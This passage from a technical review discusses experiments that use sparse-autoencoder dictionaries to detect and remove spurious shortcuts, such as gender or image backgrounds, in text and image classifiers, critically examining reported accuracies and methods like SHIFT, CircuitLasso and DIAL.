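Marks and colleagues trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could fit its data by using occupation, gender or any mixture of the two. They ran each biography through Pythia-70M, averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over the tokens and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. They tuned the training settings to get a strong classifier, not to make SHIFT work well.

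On the balanced test set, the classifier got the occupation right 61.9% of the time. If "professor" is read as "male" and "nurse" as "female", the same answers match the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Let a be the classifier's occupation accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses), and c its accuracy on those that don't (female professors and male nurses). Overall occupation accuracy is (a + c)/2. When a biography doesn't fit the pattern, a wrong occupation means a right gender, so gender accuracy is (a + 1 − c)/2. Solving the two equations gives a = 99.3% and c = 24.5%.

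The researchers then ranked the latents by their estimated effect on the classifier, using integrated gradients, the averaged-gradient method described earlier. This left 67 latents, which they inspected by hand. Many responded to gendered pronouns or names, and a few responded to nursing or to academic work. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant to the task and set them to zero. In a second version, they also refitted the logistic regression on the original training data with those latents set to zero.

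The researchers compared SHIFT with four alternatives. Concept bottleneck probing limits the classifier to a fixed list of concepts. The researchers chose 20 words related to the task, including "nurse", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and took Pythia's activation for each. They then measured how closely each biography's activation aligned with each of the 20 and trained a new classifier on only those 20 numbers. The two "skylines" use gender labels from the test set, which SHIFT does without. The feature skyline zeroes the 55 latents in the circuit that contribute most to predicting gender. The neuron skyline does the same with 55 neurons, but sets each to its average instead of zero. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data.

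| Method | Occupation accuracy | Gender accuracy (50% is ideal) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining came within three points of the oracle's accuracy in the worst group, although it used no examples of male nurses or female professors. The choice of latents mattered, since zeroing 55 random ones changed none of the three accuracies by more than 0.1 points. The dictionary also mattered, because almost none of the neurons were interpretable and the researchers therefore couldn't run SHIFT on them. The neurons that contributed most to predicting gender were also useful for predicting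 occupation.

Selecting features by hand (SHIFT) and with gender labels (the feature skyline) gave the same occupation accuracy, 88.5%. SHIFT appears 13 points more accurate on the worst group, but the skyline's figures are inconsistent. Its first two accuracies in the table imply an average of 84.2% on the two groups that break the training pattern. Even if one of those groups scored 100%, the other would have scored 68.4%, and the groups that fit the pattern would have scored higher. The worst-group accuracy should therefore be at least 68.4%, but the table gives 62.9%. Perhaps the groups weren't quite equal in size, or the numbers came from different runs. Given this inconsistency, the gap is weak evidence that a human reader does better than the labels.

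The team also repeated the experiment on the larger Gemma-2-2B, zeroing 43 of 46 latents. Gender accuracy fell from 81.9% to 51.5%, but occupation accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and worst-group accuracy reached 50.0%. If the four groups were equal in size, these figures imply that one of the groups that break the pattern scored 50% and the other about 99%. This suggests that the classifier now favoured one occupation regardless of gender, which could happen if the zeroed latents had added a steady bias towards the other. Refitting the logistic regression easily corrects such an imbalance, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 93.1% for the oracle.

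### The residual as part of the circuit

Gender could also have reached the classifier through the residual, which SHIFT leaves in place. Marks and colleagues treat the residual at each location as a unit and estimate its effect on the classifier as they do for a latent. They include a residual in the circuit if its effect is large enough, but people can't interpret it as they would a latent.

A shortcut with no latent still affects the audit because it adds to the measured effect of one or more residuals. The audit measures effects on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A shortcut that always matches the label pushes this probability the same way on every training biography, so its effects can't cancel out when averaged. But a legitimate cue with no latent also adds to the residual's effect, and the estimate doesn't separate the two.

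Deleting the whole residual isn't a practical solution. In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement, removing the residuals of the activations passed from layer to layer badly disrupted the model. Removing the residuals of the attention and MLP outputs (the two kinds of component inside each layer) did less harm. The researchers also noticed that better SAEs left less of the total effect in the residuals, and they suggest that this share could measure an SAE's quality. An auditor could also treat a large share as a warning that much of the decision depends on something nobody has interpreted.

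With the 55 latents set to zero, the classifier's gender accuracy was 54.0%, so little of the gender signal still reached it through either the residual or the remaining latents. Retraining was a harder test, because gender still predicted occupation perfectly in the training data and the new classifier could use any remaining trace of it. Its gender accuracy was 52.0%. This shows that gender was no longer the easier cue to learn, but the activations may still have contained gender, since the classifier could fit the data just as well by using occupation. An auditor couldn't run either check on an unknown shortcut, because both need biographies labelled by gender that don't follow the training pattern.

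### The same result without a dictionary

Researchers who reran the experiment in 2025 found that much of the effect came from the embedding layer. This layer turns each token into a vector before the model has processed any context, so a latent there can respond to the word "she" but not to the meaning of a sentence. Ten of the 55 latents were in this layer. Zeroing only those ten gave an occupation accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, not far below the results for all 55. Zeroing the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

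Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They raised a classifier's occupation accuracy from 59% to 86% by intervening only at the embedding, to 84% by intervening only at later layers, and to 88% by doing both.

The 2025 reanalysis then left out the SAE. The researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a probe on an early layer of Pythia-70M. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A probe at the layer used in the original experiment reached only 86.5% after the same deletion. In another model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the deletion, compared with 89% for a probe trained on balanced data. Deleting a small list of words was enough to remove this shortcut, and the classifier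 needed little of the language model beyond its embeddings.

De-Arteaga and colleagues got a very different result with the same collection of biographies. After they deleted first names and obvious gender words, a classifier could still predict gender from the remaining text about two-thirds of the time. But their task covered 28 occupations, some of them closely alike. Professors and nurses are so easy to tell apart from the text that a classifier may gain little from the weaker traces of gender once "he" and "she" are gone.

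The reanalysis concluded that Bias in Bios is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A better test would need a classifier that relies on something the model infers from context, and a comparison between SHIFT and simpler tools. Suggested classifiers included a probe that detects deception and a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training and may have learned to prefer flattering ones.

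Deleting words is not directly comparable to SHIFT, because it requires knowing that gender is the shortcut, and SHIFT is meant for auditors who don't know that. In this case, though, the shortcut would have been easy to find. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so counting which words best separate the two classes would presumably have put "he" and "she" near the top. The experiment therefore can't show whether an SAE finds shortcuts that a word count would miss, such as a tone or a style of argument.

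### A score for removing the shortcut

Reading dozens of latents by hand for every new SAE would be slow, so Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs. Their score, which they call spurious correlation removal, measures how far the ablation moves the classifier from its original accuracy towards the oracle's:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

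SHIFT on Pythia-70M without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6/31.1, or 0.86. A score of 0 means that the ablation did not improve accuracy, and 1 means that it improved accuracy as much as training on balanced data.

The score uses average accuracy, so it can hide differences in the worst group. Zeroing the ten embedding latents scores 0.76 and zeroing the other 45 scores 0.71, but the same calculation on worst-group accuracy gives 0.71 and 0.51.

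To choose which latents to zero, the benchmark first ranks them by

(direction of the latent · weights of the probe) × (average strength on one class − average strength on the other)

The first factor is w·vᵢ, the weight that the linear classifier gives to the latent's direction. The second is the difference between the latent's average strengths on the two classes, so a latent that is equally active on both has a rank score of zero, however large its weight. For example, a latent with a weight of 0.5 and an average strength of 2.0 on nurses and 0.4 on professors has a rank score of 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.4) = 0.8.

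This ranking can't separate gender from occupation in the biased training data, because the two are perfectly correlated there. Karvonen and colleagues handle this with either of two rules. The first follows the original SHIFT in ranking latents by their effect on the biased probe, but a language model replaces the human who decides which ones are unrelated to the task. The second trains another probe to predict the shortcut itself and zeroes the latents that matter most to that probe. This rule needs no judge and runs in seconds, but it requires gender labels on data where gender and occupation don't coincide, since otherwise the gender probe would be identical to an occupation probe.

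They used the score to compare types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, zeroing up to 50 latents. The standard type, with the penalty on latent strength described earlier, did worse than two newer ones: TopK, which keeps only the k strongest latents, and JumpReLU, which drops latents below a learned threshold. Both newer types scored highest with 20 to 100 latents active per token. On Pythia-70M, a TopK SAE at one layer raised occupation accuracy to 90%, while the 16 standard SAEs of the original design reached 88%. One likely reason is the λ/2 shortfall of standard SAEs, which TopK SAEs don't have. The researchers trained dictionaries of 8 times the activation width on both models, and also of 32 times on Pythia, but they mainly emphasise differences in type and sparsity.

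The benchmark also covers a second pair of occupations (architects and journalists) and Amazon product reviews, where the two confounded labels are product type and whether the review is positive. It later became part of SAEBench, a wider set of tests for SAEs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same task to evaluate combinations of SAEs.

Planting a correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that the classifier will rely on it. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B with large batches, its gender accuracy stayed below 55%, leaving little shortcut to remove. With smaller batches, the probes used the two cues more evenly but still relied mainly on occupation. The researchers therefore reversed the task for this model and ablated occupation to improve the prediction of gender. With the best SAE for professors and nurses, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83%,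 and occupation accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE can separate two concepts, since it treats them symmetrically. But a high score on Gemma doesn't mean that the SAE removed a shortcut, because the test removed occupation, the cue the classifier was supposed to use.

A related measure from the same work, targeted probe perturbation, does not use a shortcut. It trains a probe for each class in a multi-class data set, zeroes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether only that probe gets worse. When no language model filtered the latents, a randomly initialised SAE did relatively well on this measure. Its latents were not learned from data, and they were not sparse, since about 9,000 were active at once in a model whose activations have only 2,304 numbers. An SAE can therefore separate known concepts well with latents that no auditor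 could read.

### Faster selection with CircuitLasso

SHIFT estimates effects by running gradients through the model, which takes more compute as models grow. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose CircuitLasso, which needs less compute. For biographies, they average the strength of each SAE latent at one layer over the tokens and fit a linear classifier to those averages. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them towards zero. They then rank the latents by the size of their weights, pick out the gender-related ones by hand and zero them.

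To find out what a latent represents, the researchers collect the words that activate it strongly, then change a word and check whether the latent still activates. In one example from a grammar test, a latent in GPT-2 small had an activation of 1.35 on "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry", which dropped to zero when they replaced the word with "him".

CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds to select latents on Pythia-70M, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model tested, it took 107.4 seconds, compared with 908.4. These times exclude the manual reading. Depending on the model, CircuitLasso selected 41 to 59 latents and SHIFT selected 49 to 71, so even at one minute per latent, the reading would take much longer than the computation for either method. CircuitLasso would save an auditor some time, but mostly on the computation.

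Yin and colleagues also tested the alternatives on all three models. The table shows worst-group accuracy. "Sparse probing" means a linear classifier trained on a small number of SAE latents.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
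| CircuitLasso | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

On the smallest model, the two dictionary methods with retraining score about 20 points higher than concept bottleneck probing. On Gemma-2-9B, concept bottleneck probing with 20 handwritten words does as well as CircuitLasso and slightly better than SHIFT. This may be because a larger model represents concepts such as "nurse" and "professor" with less gender information mixed in, so a classifier restricted to those concepts picks up less gender. Anyone who can describe the task in 20 words may not need a dictionary to keep gender out of the classifier. Unlike concept bottleneck probing, though, a dictionary shows what the original classifier was using.

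Differences of a few points in the table mean little. Two of the retrained classifiers beat the oracle on Gemma-2-2B, although the oracle is meant to be an upper bound. On the same model, ablation raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0% in SHIFT's original experiment, and from 4.1% to 43.7% when Yin and colleagues reran it. They claim their method is faster and treat any gain in accuracy as a side benefit.

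SHIFT leaves the residual in place, but CircuitLasso passes only the latents to its classifier, so nothing in the residual can affect the answer. The classifier therefore can't use a shortcut that no latent represents, though it can still use one blended into a legitimate latent. However, CircuitLasso's classifier is a new one, built on top of the dictionary. An existing classifier also uses the residual, so an auditor can't assume that the two rely on the same cues.

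What an audit removes can also depend on how it ranks latents. In Gemma-2-9B, *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared latents chosen by attribution, which estimates their effect on the model's output, with latents chosen by correlation. Ablating the attribution-chosen latents reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions without harming the model's ability to recognise the demographic associations of names. Ablating the correlation-chosen latents worked better against bias related to education. Someone who already knows which bias to remove can try both rankings and keep the one that works. SHIFT, the benchmark's first rule and CircuitLasso all rank latents by their weight in the classifier or their effect on it. An auditor who doesn't know the shortcut can't tell whether that ranking has pushed it below the threshold.

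### Separation and recall

All these experiments start from a known shortcut and measure how well the dictionary separates it from the task. Several also use the shortcut's labels to choose the latents, as the feature skyline and the benchmark's faster rule do. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which reports a 12.5% gain in worst-group accuracy from SAEs trained on specialised data, chose its latents by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. Results like these show that a dictionary contains latents that could be used to remove gender, but not that an auditor would have picked them out without the labels.

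SHIFT and CircuitLasso select latents without using labels, but the people who read the latents knew what to look for. Marks and colleagues judged the 67 latents themselves, after building a data set in which gender was the shortcut. A blind test would give the latents to readers who knew only the task, and would include classifiers with no planted shortcut to measure how often the readers removed legitimate latents.

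Gender is also an easy shortcut for a dictionary to learn, because gendered pronouns are among the most common words in English. Success with "he" and "she" is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary will capture cues that are rare in general text or that appear only alongside a legitimate cue.

An audit can score worse for finding a second shortcut, because Marks and colleagues balanced the test set only for gender. Suppose nurses' biographies more often came from clinic websites and ended with a telephone number. The number would predict "nurse" for both men and women, so an audit that removed this shortcut would lower the classifier's accuracy and score worse than one that missed it.

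To measure an audit's recall, an experiment would need to plant many shortcuts of different kinds, hide them from the auditors, and count how many they find. If the auditors find the only shortcut planted, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any recall above 5%. Finding 14 out of 14 would put recall above 80% at the same confidence level, because an audit with 80% recall would find all 14 only 4.4% of the time. This bound would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones, so the 14 would have to include faint cues, rare cues and cues tied to the task, not just variations on a pronoun.

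## Experiments with planted shortcuts in image classifiers

In the biography experiments, deleting a few pronouns worked about as well as using a dictionary. Images rarely allow such a simple fix, because an auditor can't list the pixels that make up a water background. Several research groups have therefore tried dictionaries on image classifiers with known shortcuts. Their experiments differ most in how much information about the shortcut the researchers supplied. Some supplied labels for the images that contained the cue, some only the cue's name, and one group also tried supplying nothing.

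### With labels for the shortcut

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), fine-tuned AlexNet and ResNet50 on Waterbirds and on the ISIC skin photographs. They trained an SAE on each classifier's own training images, using activations from the layer just before the final linear one. They then labeled 25 to 200 images from each of the four groups, with 1 if the image contained the cue and 0 if it didn't. They computed the correlation between these labels and each latent's strength, zeroed the 1% of latents with the highest correlation, and passed the SAE's reconstruction to the classifier's unchanged final layer.

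The table shows worst-group accuracy for this method, called muting, and for group subsampling, which trains on equal numbers of images from every group.

| Classifier and data | Original | Muting, 25 labels per group | Muting, 200 labels | Subsampling, 25 labels | Subsampling, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC | 33.5 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 27.7 | 58.1 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 52.8 | 58.9 | 45.2 | 66.5 |
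| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 59.0 | 76.2 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 | 50.3 | 53.1 | 72.1 |

The best result is for ResNet50 on ISIC, where muting raised accuracy on the worst group (malignant lesions with a coloured patch) from 33.5% to about 75%, regardless of the number of labels. With only 100 test images per group, the true accuracy after muting could be anywhere from about 65% to 83%, but the gain is much larger than this uncertainty. Ahsan and colleagues take the similar results across label counts as a sign that a few latents clearly encode the patch.

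Muting worked much less well for AlexNet on Waterbirds, where it never raised worst-group accuracy above 51%, while subsampling reached 72.1%. The SAE was trained only on data in which the background matched the bird in 95% of images, so it may have merged the two cues. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the SAE for ResNet50 was trained on the same images.

The researchers also tried using labeled images from only one class, such as benign lesions with and without a patch. With 25 images of each kind, muting still brought ResNet50 to 74.3% on ISIC. This works because all 50 images have the same diagnosis, so a latent can't correlate with the patch by tracking the diagnosis. Labeling is much easier because the auditor doesn't have to find any of the rare malignant lesions with a patch, but the auditor still has to know that patches are the problem.

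On Waterbirds with ResNet50, muting the first few latents raised accuracy sharply, and accuracy then stayed level until more than 70% of the dictionary was muted. Ahsan and colleagues count this as an advantage because nobody has to tune the percentage. But it also means accuracy can't be used to identify which latents carried the background, since muting 1% and muting 50% give about the same accuracy.

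Unlike SHIFT, this method passes only the reconstruction to the final layer, dropping the residual. The results table doesn't include a reconstruction with nothing muted, so some of the change could come from losing the residual.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP as the classifier. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained together so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings (output vectors). To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the task. Waterbirds therefore exposes a reliance on backgrounds that CLIP learned from its own training data, rather than teaching the model a shortcut.

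Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on each of the 12 layers of CLIP's image network, most of them on ImageNet and some on Waterbirds or CelebA. They split the task's training images by whether they contained the cue, and selected the latents whose average activation was higher by at least a threshold when the cue was present. They tried many thresholds on validation images. Under a strict rule, they chose the threshold that did best on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. They then zeroed the selected latents, one layer at a time.

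On Waterbirds, the strict rule raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer and had no effect in seven of the 12 layers. The relaxed rule raised it to 36.6%. On CelebA, where this study predicts gender and treats blond hair as the shortcut, the strict rule raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the relaxed rule raised it to 86.7%. The CelebA accuracies move in steps of 0.56 points, which is consistent with a worst group of 180 faces, so the strict rule corrected a net total of about six faces. These results come from the layers with the best test scores, so they slightly overstate how well the method works. Zeroing random latents changed almost nothing, and zeroing the network's own neurons helped slightly on CelebA and not at all on Waterbirds, so the selected latents did contain something specific to the cue.

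Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue like a background is easiest to separate in early layers, before the network mixes it with other things, and a local cue like hair colour in later ones. The SAE's training data made little difference here. Under the relaxed rule, the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 30.8% with an SAE trained on ImageNet and 30.2% with one of the same type trained on Waterbirds.

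The method worked much better on a cue that the researchers could add to images themselves. If someone writes the word "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP often answers "tiger". Joseph and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs with copies that had words written on them and selected the latents that responded to the writing. They also added any latent with a direction close to that of a selected one, in case the comparison had missed some. Zeroing the resulting 495 latents raised accuracy on three sets of images with misleading words from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The copies differ from the originals only in the writing, so comparing them isolates the cue, which comparing photographs sorted by background can't do.

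### With one photograph and a person to read it

A person can also pick out the latent by looking at what the classifier computes on a single image. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), did this for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using a TopK SAE trained for every layer. To explain a decision, they started at the last layer and took the three latents that contributed most to the predicted class's score. They then moved back one layer at a time, each time taking the three latents that contributed most to the ones already chosen. This kept the explanation small enough to read. They estimated the contributions with gradients, as in SHIFT, and corrected for the noise that is common in vision transformers.

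Kim and colleagues applied it to seven ImageNet classes for which earlier work had already reported spurious cues. One was "freight car", whose photographs often show graffiti. For each class, they took one image containing the cue and checked whether any of the chosen latents represented it. For "freight car", three latents in one layer, representing graffiti, containers and wheels, fed the "freight car" latent in the next.

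The researchers found the cue in all seven classes, then ablated the latent they had picked. They measured the AUC for telling photographs of the class from ones that show only the cue. Averaged over the classes, it rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, an earlier method that analyses all the training images of each class, reached an AUC of 0.917. Ablating one latent picked from one photograph gave about 80% of SpuFix's improvement in AUC.

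This is closer to a measurement of recall than anything in the text experiments. Seven successes in seven attempts put the success rate above 65% at 95% confidence. But that rate applies to strong cues that others had already reported, photographs chosen because they showed the cue, and readers who knew what they were looking for. A reader without that knowledge would probably still pick out "graffiti" next to "containers" and "wheels", but might find a cue such as a typical camera angle harder to recognise.

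### With only the shortcut's name

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, a method that needs no labels for individual images, only the name of the cue, such as "male" and "female" or "water background" and "land background". DIAL works on the final image embedding of CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM). The SAEs were trained on CC3M, a set of captioned web images, or, for the medical tests, on captioned medical images.

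DIAL uses CLIP itself to sort the images by whether they show the cue, comparing each with a prompt such as "a photo of a male" and its negation. It then scores each latent as Karvonen and colleagues did for biographies, but replaces the probe's weight with the cosine between the latent's direction and the embedding of the cue's name. It treats the highest-scoring latents, up to a set share of the total, as the shortcut. The cosine mattered little, so the cue's name is useful mainly for sorting the images. On Waterbirds with the larger of two CLIP models, worst-group accuracy was 68.7% with the full score, 68.9% with only the difference in average strength and 50.3% with only the cosine.

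Yalavarthi and colleagues don't zero the selected latents. They remove everything in the embedding that lies along the latents' directions:

corrected embedding = x̂ − λQQᵀx̂

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, the columns of Q are perpendicular directions spanning the same space as the selected latents, and λ (not the earlier sparsity penalty) sets how much to remove, from 0 to 1. Before this step, they weight each latent by how well it agrees with the set's average direction and drop those with the lowest weights. The weights on the latents they keep have no effect, because rescaling a direction doesn't change the space it spans.

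To compare zeroing with projection, suppose a shortcut latent has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and another latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. The reconstruction is (3, 0) + (3, 4) = (6, 4). Zeroing the shortcut latent leaves (3, 4), which still extends 3 units along the shortcut's direction, while projection with λ = 1 leaves (0, 4). Removing those 3 units is right if the second latent is a fragment of the same shortcut, but it does damage if that latent is a legitimate cue. Projection did much better than zeroing in the researchers' tests, and they suggest that zeroing leaves parts of the shortcut in latents that nobody selected. That would fit a dictionary that splits or mixes cues.

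The corrected embedding starts from x̂, so, like CircuitLasso, it discards the residual and any useful information in it. The effect is easy to see on Waterbirds, where the researchers tried three SAEs of different quality with the larger CLIP model. As the reconstruction loss fell from 0.44 to 0.075 and 0.019, average accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.2% and 82.0%, and worst-group accuracy from 41.5% to 49.3% and 68.5%. On CelebA, a similar range of losses made almost no difference. The SAEs differ in more than their loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it suggests that a poor dictionary can lose information about the bird as well as the background.

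An auditor could also easily check how many answers depend on the discarded residual ε. Choosing the closer of two phrases is a linear test on the image embedding. Its weights w are the difference between the two text embeddings, which have equal length, so the residual contributes w·ε to each image's score. Yalavarthi and colleagues don't report this check. They also describe their procedure for choosing λ and the other settings for the original embeddings, which still contain the residual.

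### With no description of the shortcut

DIAL+ is the version for cues that nobody has named. It has to find the shortcut itself, in three steps:

1. For each image, it zeroes every latent in turn and checks whether CLIP's answer changes. A latent that changes the answer is influential for that image.
2. It picks out suspicious images. It groups the images by CLIP's own answers and computes the centre of each group. An image is suspicious if its embedding lies closer to the centre of a different group, or if its nearest neighbours mostly got a different answer.
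3. For each latent, it counts the suspicious images on which that latent is influential. The latents with the highest counts become the shortcut, and the projection removes them.

The procedure doesn't test whether a latent is relevant to the task. It treats a latent as spurious if it often decides the answer for images that seem to be in the wrong group. A latent for webbed feet could meet that criterion on photographs of unusual birds. The first step also considers latents one at a time, so DIAL+ won't find a background that is spread over five latents if no single one changes the answer.

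The table compares worst-group accuracy for the two versions. ViT-B/32 is a smaller CLIP model than ViT-L/14. The CelebA task is to predict hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. The results on the two medical datasets are for BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on biomedical images.

| Data and model | Original | DIAL (given the name) | DIAL+ (given nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
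| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 |

In five of the six rows, DIAL+ comes within three points of DIAL, so the name made little difference. The COVID-19 gain is tiny in any case, consistent with one more correct answer in a group of 29. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, however, DIAL gained 11 points and DIAL+ gained less than one. Average accuracy was 68.48% both before and after DIAL+, so an auditor could not have used it to tell whether DIAL+ had worked.

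Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that Waterbirds is difficult because land and water backgrounds vary too much for a short description to capture. This may explain why DIAL does worse there than on CelebA, but DIAL+ doesn't use a description. Perhaps the smaller model spreads the background over more latents, so that few of them change an answer on their own. Checking this would require knowing which latents DIAL+ selected, but the results include only accuracies.

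On ViT-L/14, DIAL+, which corrects only suspicious images, raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 69.2%. Correcting every image raised it only to 51.6%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore depends on choosing which images to correct, a step that doesn't use the dictionary.

The choice of SAE also matters. With DIAL on Waterbirds and ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 68.7% with the researchers' preferred SAE, a Matryoshka SAE (which learns coarse and fine reconstructions together), but 56.0% with a JumpReLU SAE and 41.5% with a version of TopK. On the COVID-19 images, the JumpReLU and TopK alternatives gave worst-group accuracies of 34.5% and 20.7%, below the uncorrected model's 44.8%. An SAE trained on about 4,600 Waterbirds images reached a worst-group accuracy of 49.3%. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to the small number of images, though the correlation between bird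 and background in them could also have contributed.

Anyone who knows the cue's name can also try simpler methods. Ideal Words, which averages the text embeddings of prompts that combine each class with each background, reached 60.3% on ViT-B/32, ahead of DIAL's 52.8%. On ViT-L/14 it reached 64.2%, a little behind DIAL. For comparison, *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce spurious correlations without SAEs, lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for a method that uses group labels and 88.7% for one that uses none. The comparison is only rough because those methods use different models and train on the task.

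### With an AI judge reading the latents

Kim and colleagues needed a person to recognise the graffiti. Fel and colleagues used a language model for this, and removed the shortcut during training instead of ablating it afterwards. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the classifier's reliance on a chosen direction v. For a linear classifier with weights w, the simplest version of the penalty is (w·v)², the square of the weight the classifier gives to v.

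The researchers first tested the penalty on Waterbirds without an SAE, using a training set in which the background always matched the bird. To get the direction v, they placed 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaged the difference between the activations. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalty at the last layer of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, depending on the form of the penalty. When they kept DINOv2's weights fixed, v gave about 90%, while the direction of a probe trained to detect the background on the same images gave about 80%. The best direction for detecting a cue is therefore not always the best one for removing it, which is a reason for caution about methods that select latents by how well they track the cue.

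Some ways of removing background information only hid it from linear probes. When Fel and colleagues erased the linear trace of the background at the ninth layer and let the network keep training, a new linear probe at that layer could hardly detect the background (AUC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe still detected it easily (AUC above 0.98). Two layers later, a linear probe could detect it again. An auditor who checked only the ninth layer with a linear probe would have concluded that the shortcut was gone.

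The experiment with the AI judge used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. The training set had 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The classifier was a linear layer on top of RAD-DINO, an image model for X-rays, with its weights frozen. The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents on RAD-DINO's output and kept the 120 latents that best separated training X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without.

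For each latent, the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, saw a row of the five X-rays that activated the latent most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, but no drain labels or statistics about the latent. Fel and colleagues ran it with two prompts. The prompt mentioned earlier, which lists drains among the spurious cues, also includes the fact that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data has a drain. With this prompt, the judge flagged 24 latents as drains or tubes. With the other prompt, which doesn't mention drains, the judge had to look for anything that isn't evidence of a collapsed lung but could correlate with the diagnosis, such as medical devices, image borders, text and patient positioning. It flagged 38 latents, including 18 of those 24.

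So the judge found most of the drain latents without being told about drains, but it did have help. "Medical devices or hardware" is a broad category that includes drains, and an auditor who thought of it would probably have thought of drains too. The researchers also showed the judge only 120 of the 12,288 latents, which they had chosen for their association with the diagnosis.

The researchers then used the flagged latents to find a direction to penalise. They ranked 600 other X-rays by how strongly these latents responded, and within each diagnosis they paired the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The average difference across the 240 pairs gave them the direction, and they could add up to seven further directions in which the pairs differed. The resulting sets of eight directions contained almost all of the drain direction they had computed from drain labels. The projection of that direction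 onto each set had a length of 0.98, where 1 would mean complete overlap.

That calculation didn't use drain labels, but the researchers had used them to assemble the 600 X-rays, 150 for each combination of diagnosis and drain. Half of the patients with a collapsed lung therefore had no drain, whereas every patient with a collapsed lung in the classifier's training set had one. An auditor who didn't suspect drains would have no reason to collect such a set. Fel and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on labeled validation images to choose the number of directions and the other settings.

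Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the researchers trained on data balanced for drains. With the judge's directions, several forms of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%, and the two prompts performed similarly. But the test set had only 25 patients per group, and 14 correct out of 25 (56.0%) is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 76%, so the experiment can't show that the judge's directions beat balanced training. The experiment is better evidence that the judge's latents led to the drain direction, because the overlap of 0.98 doesn't depend on those 25 patients.

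### The hints that remain

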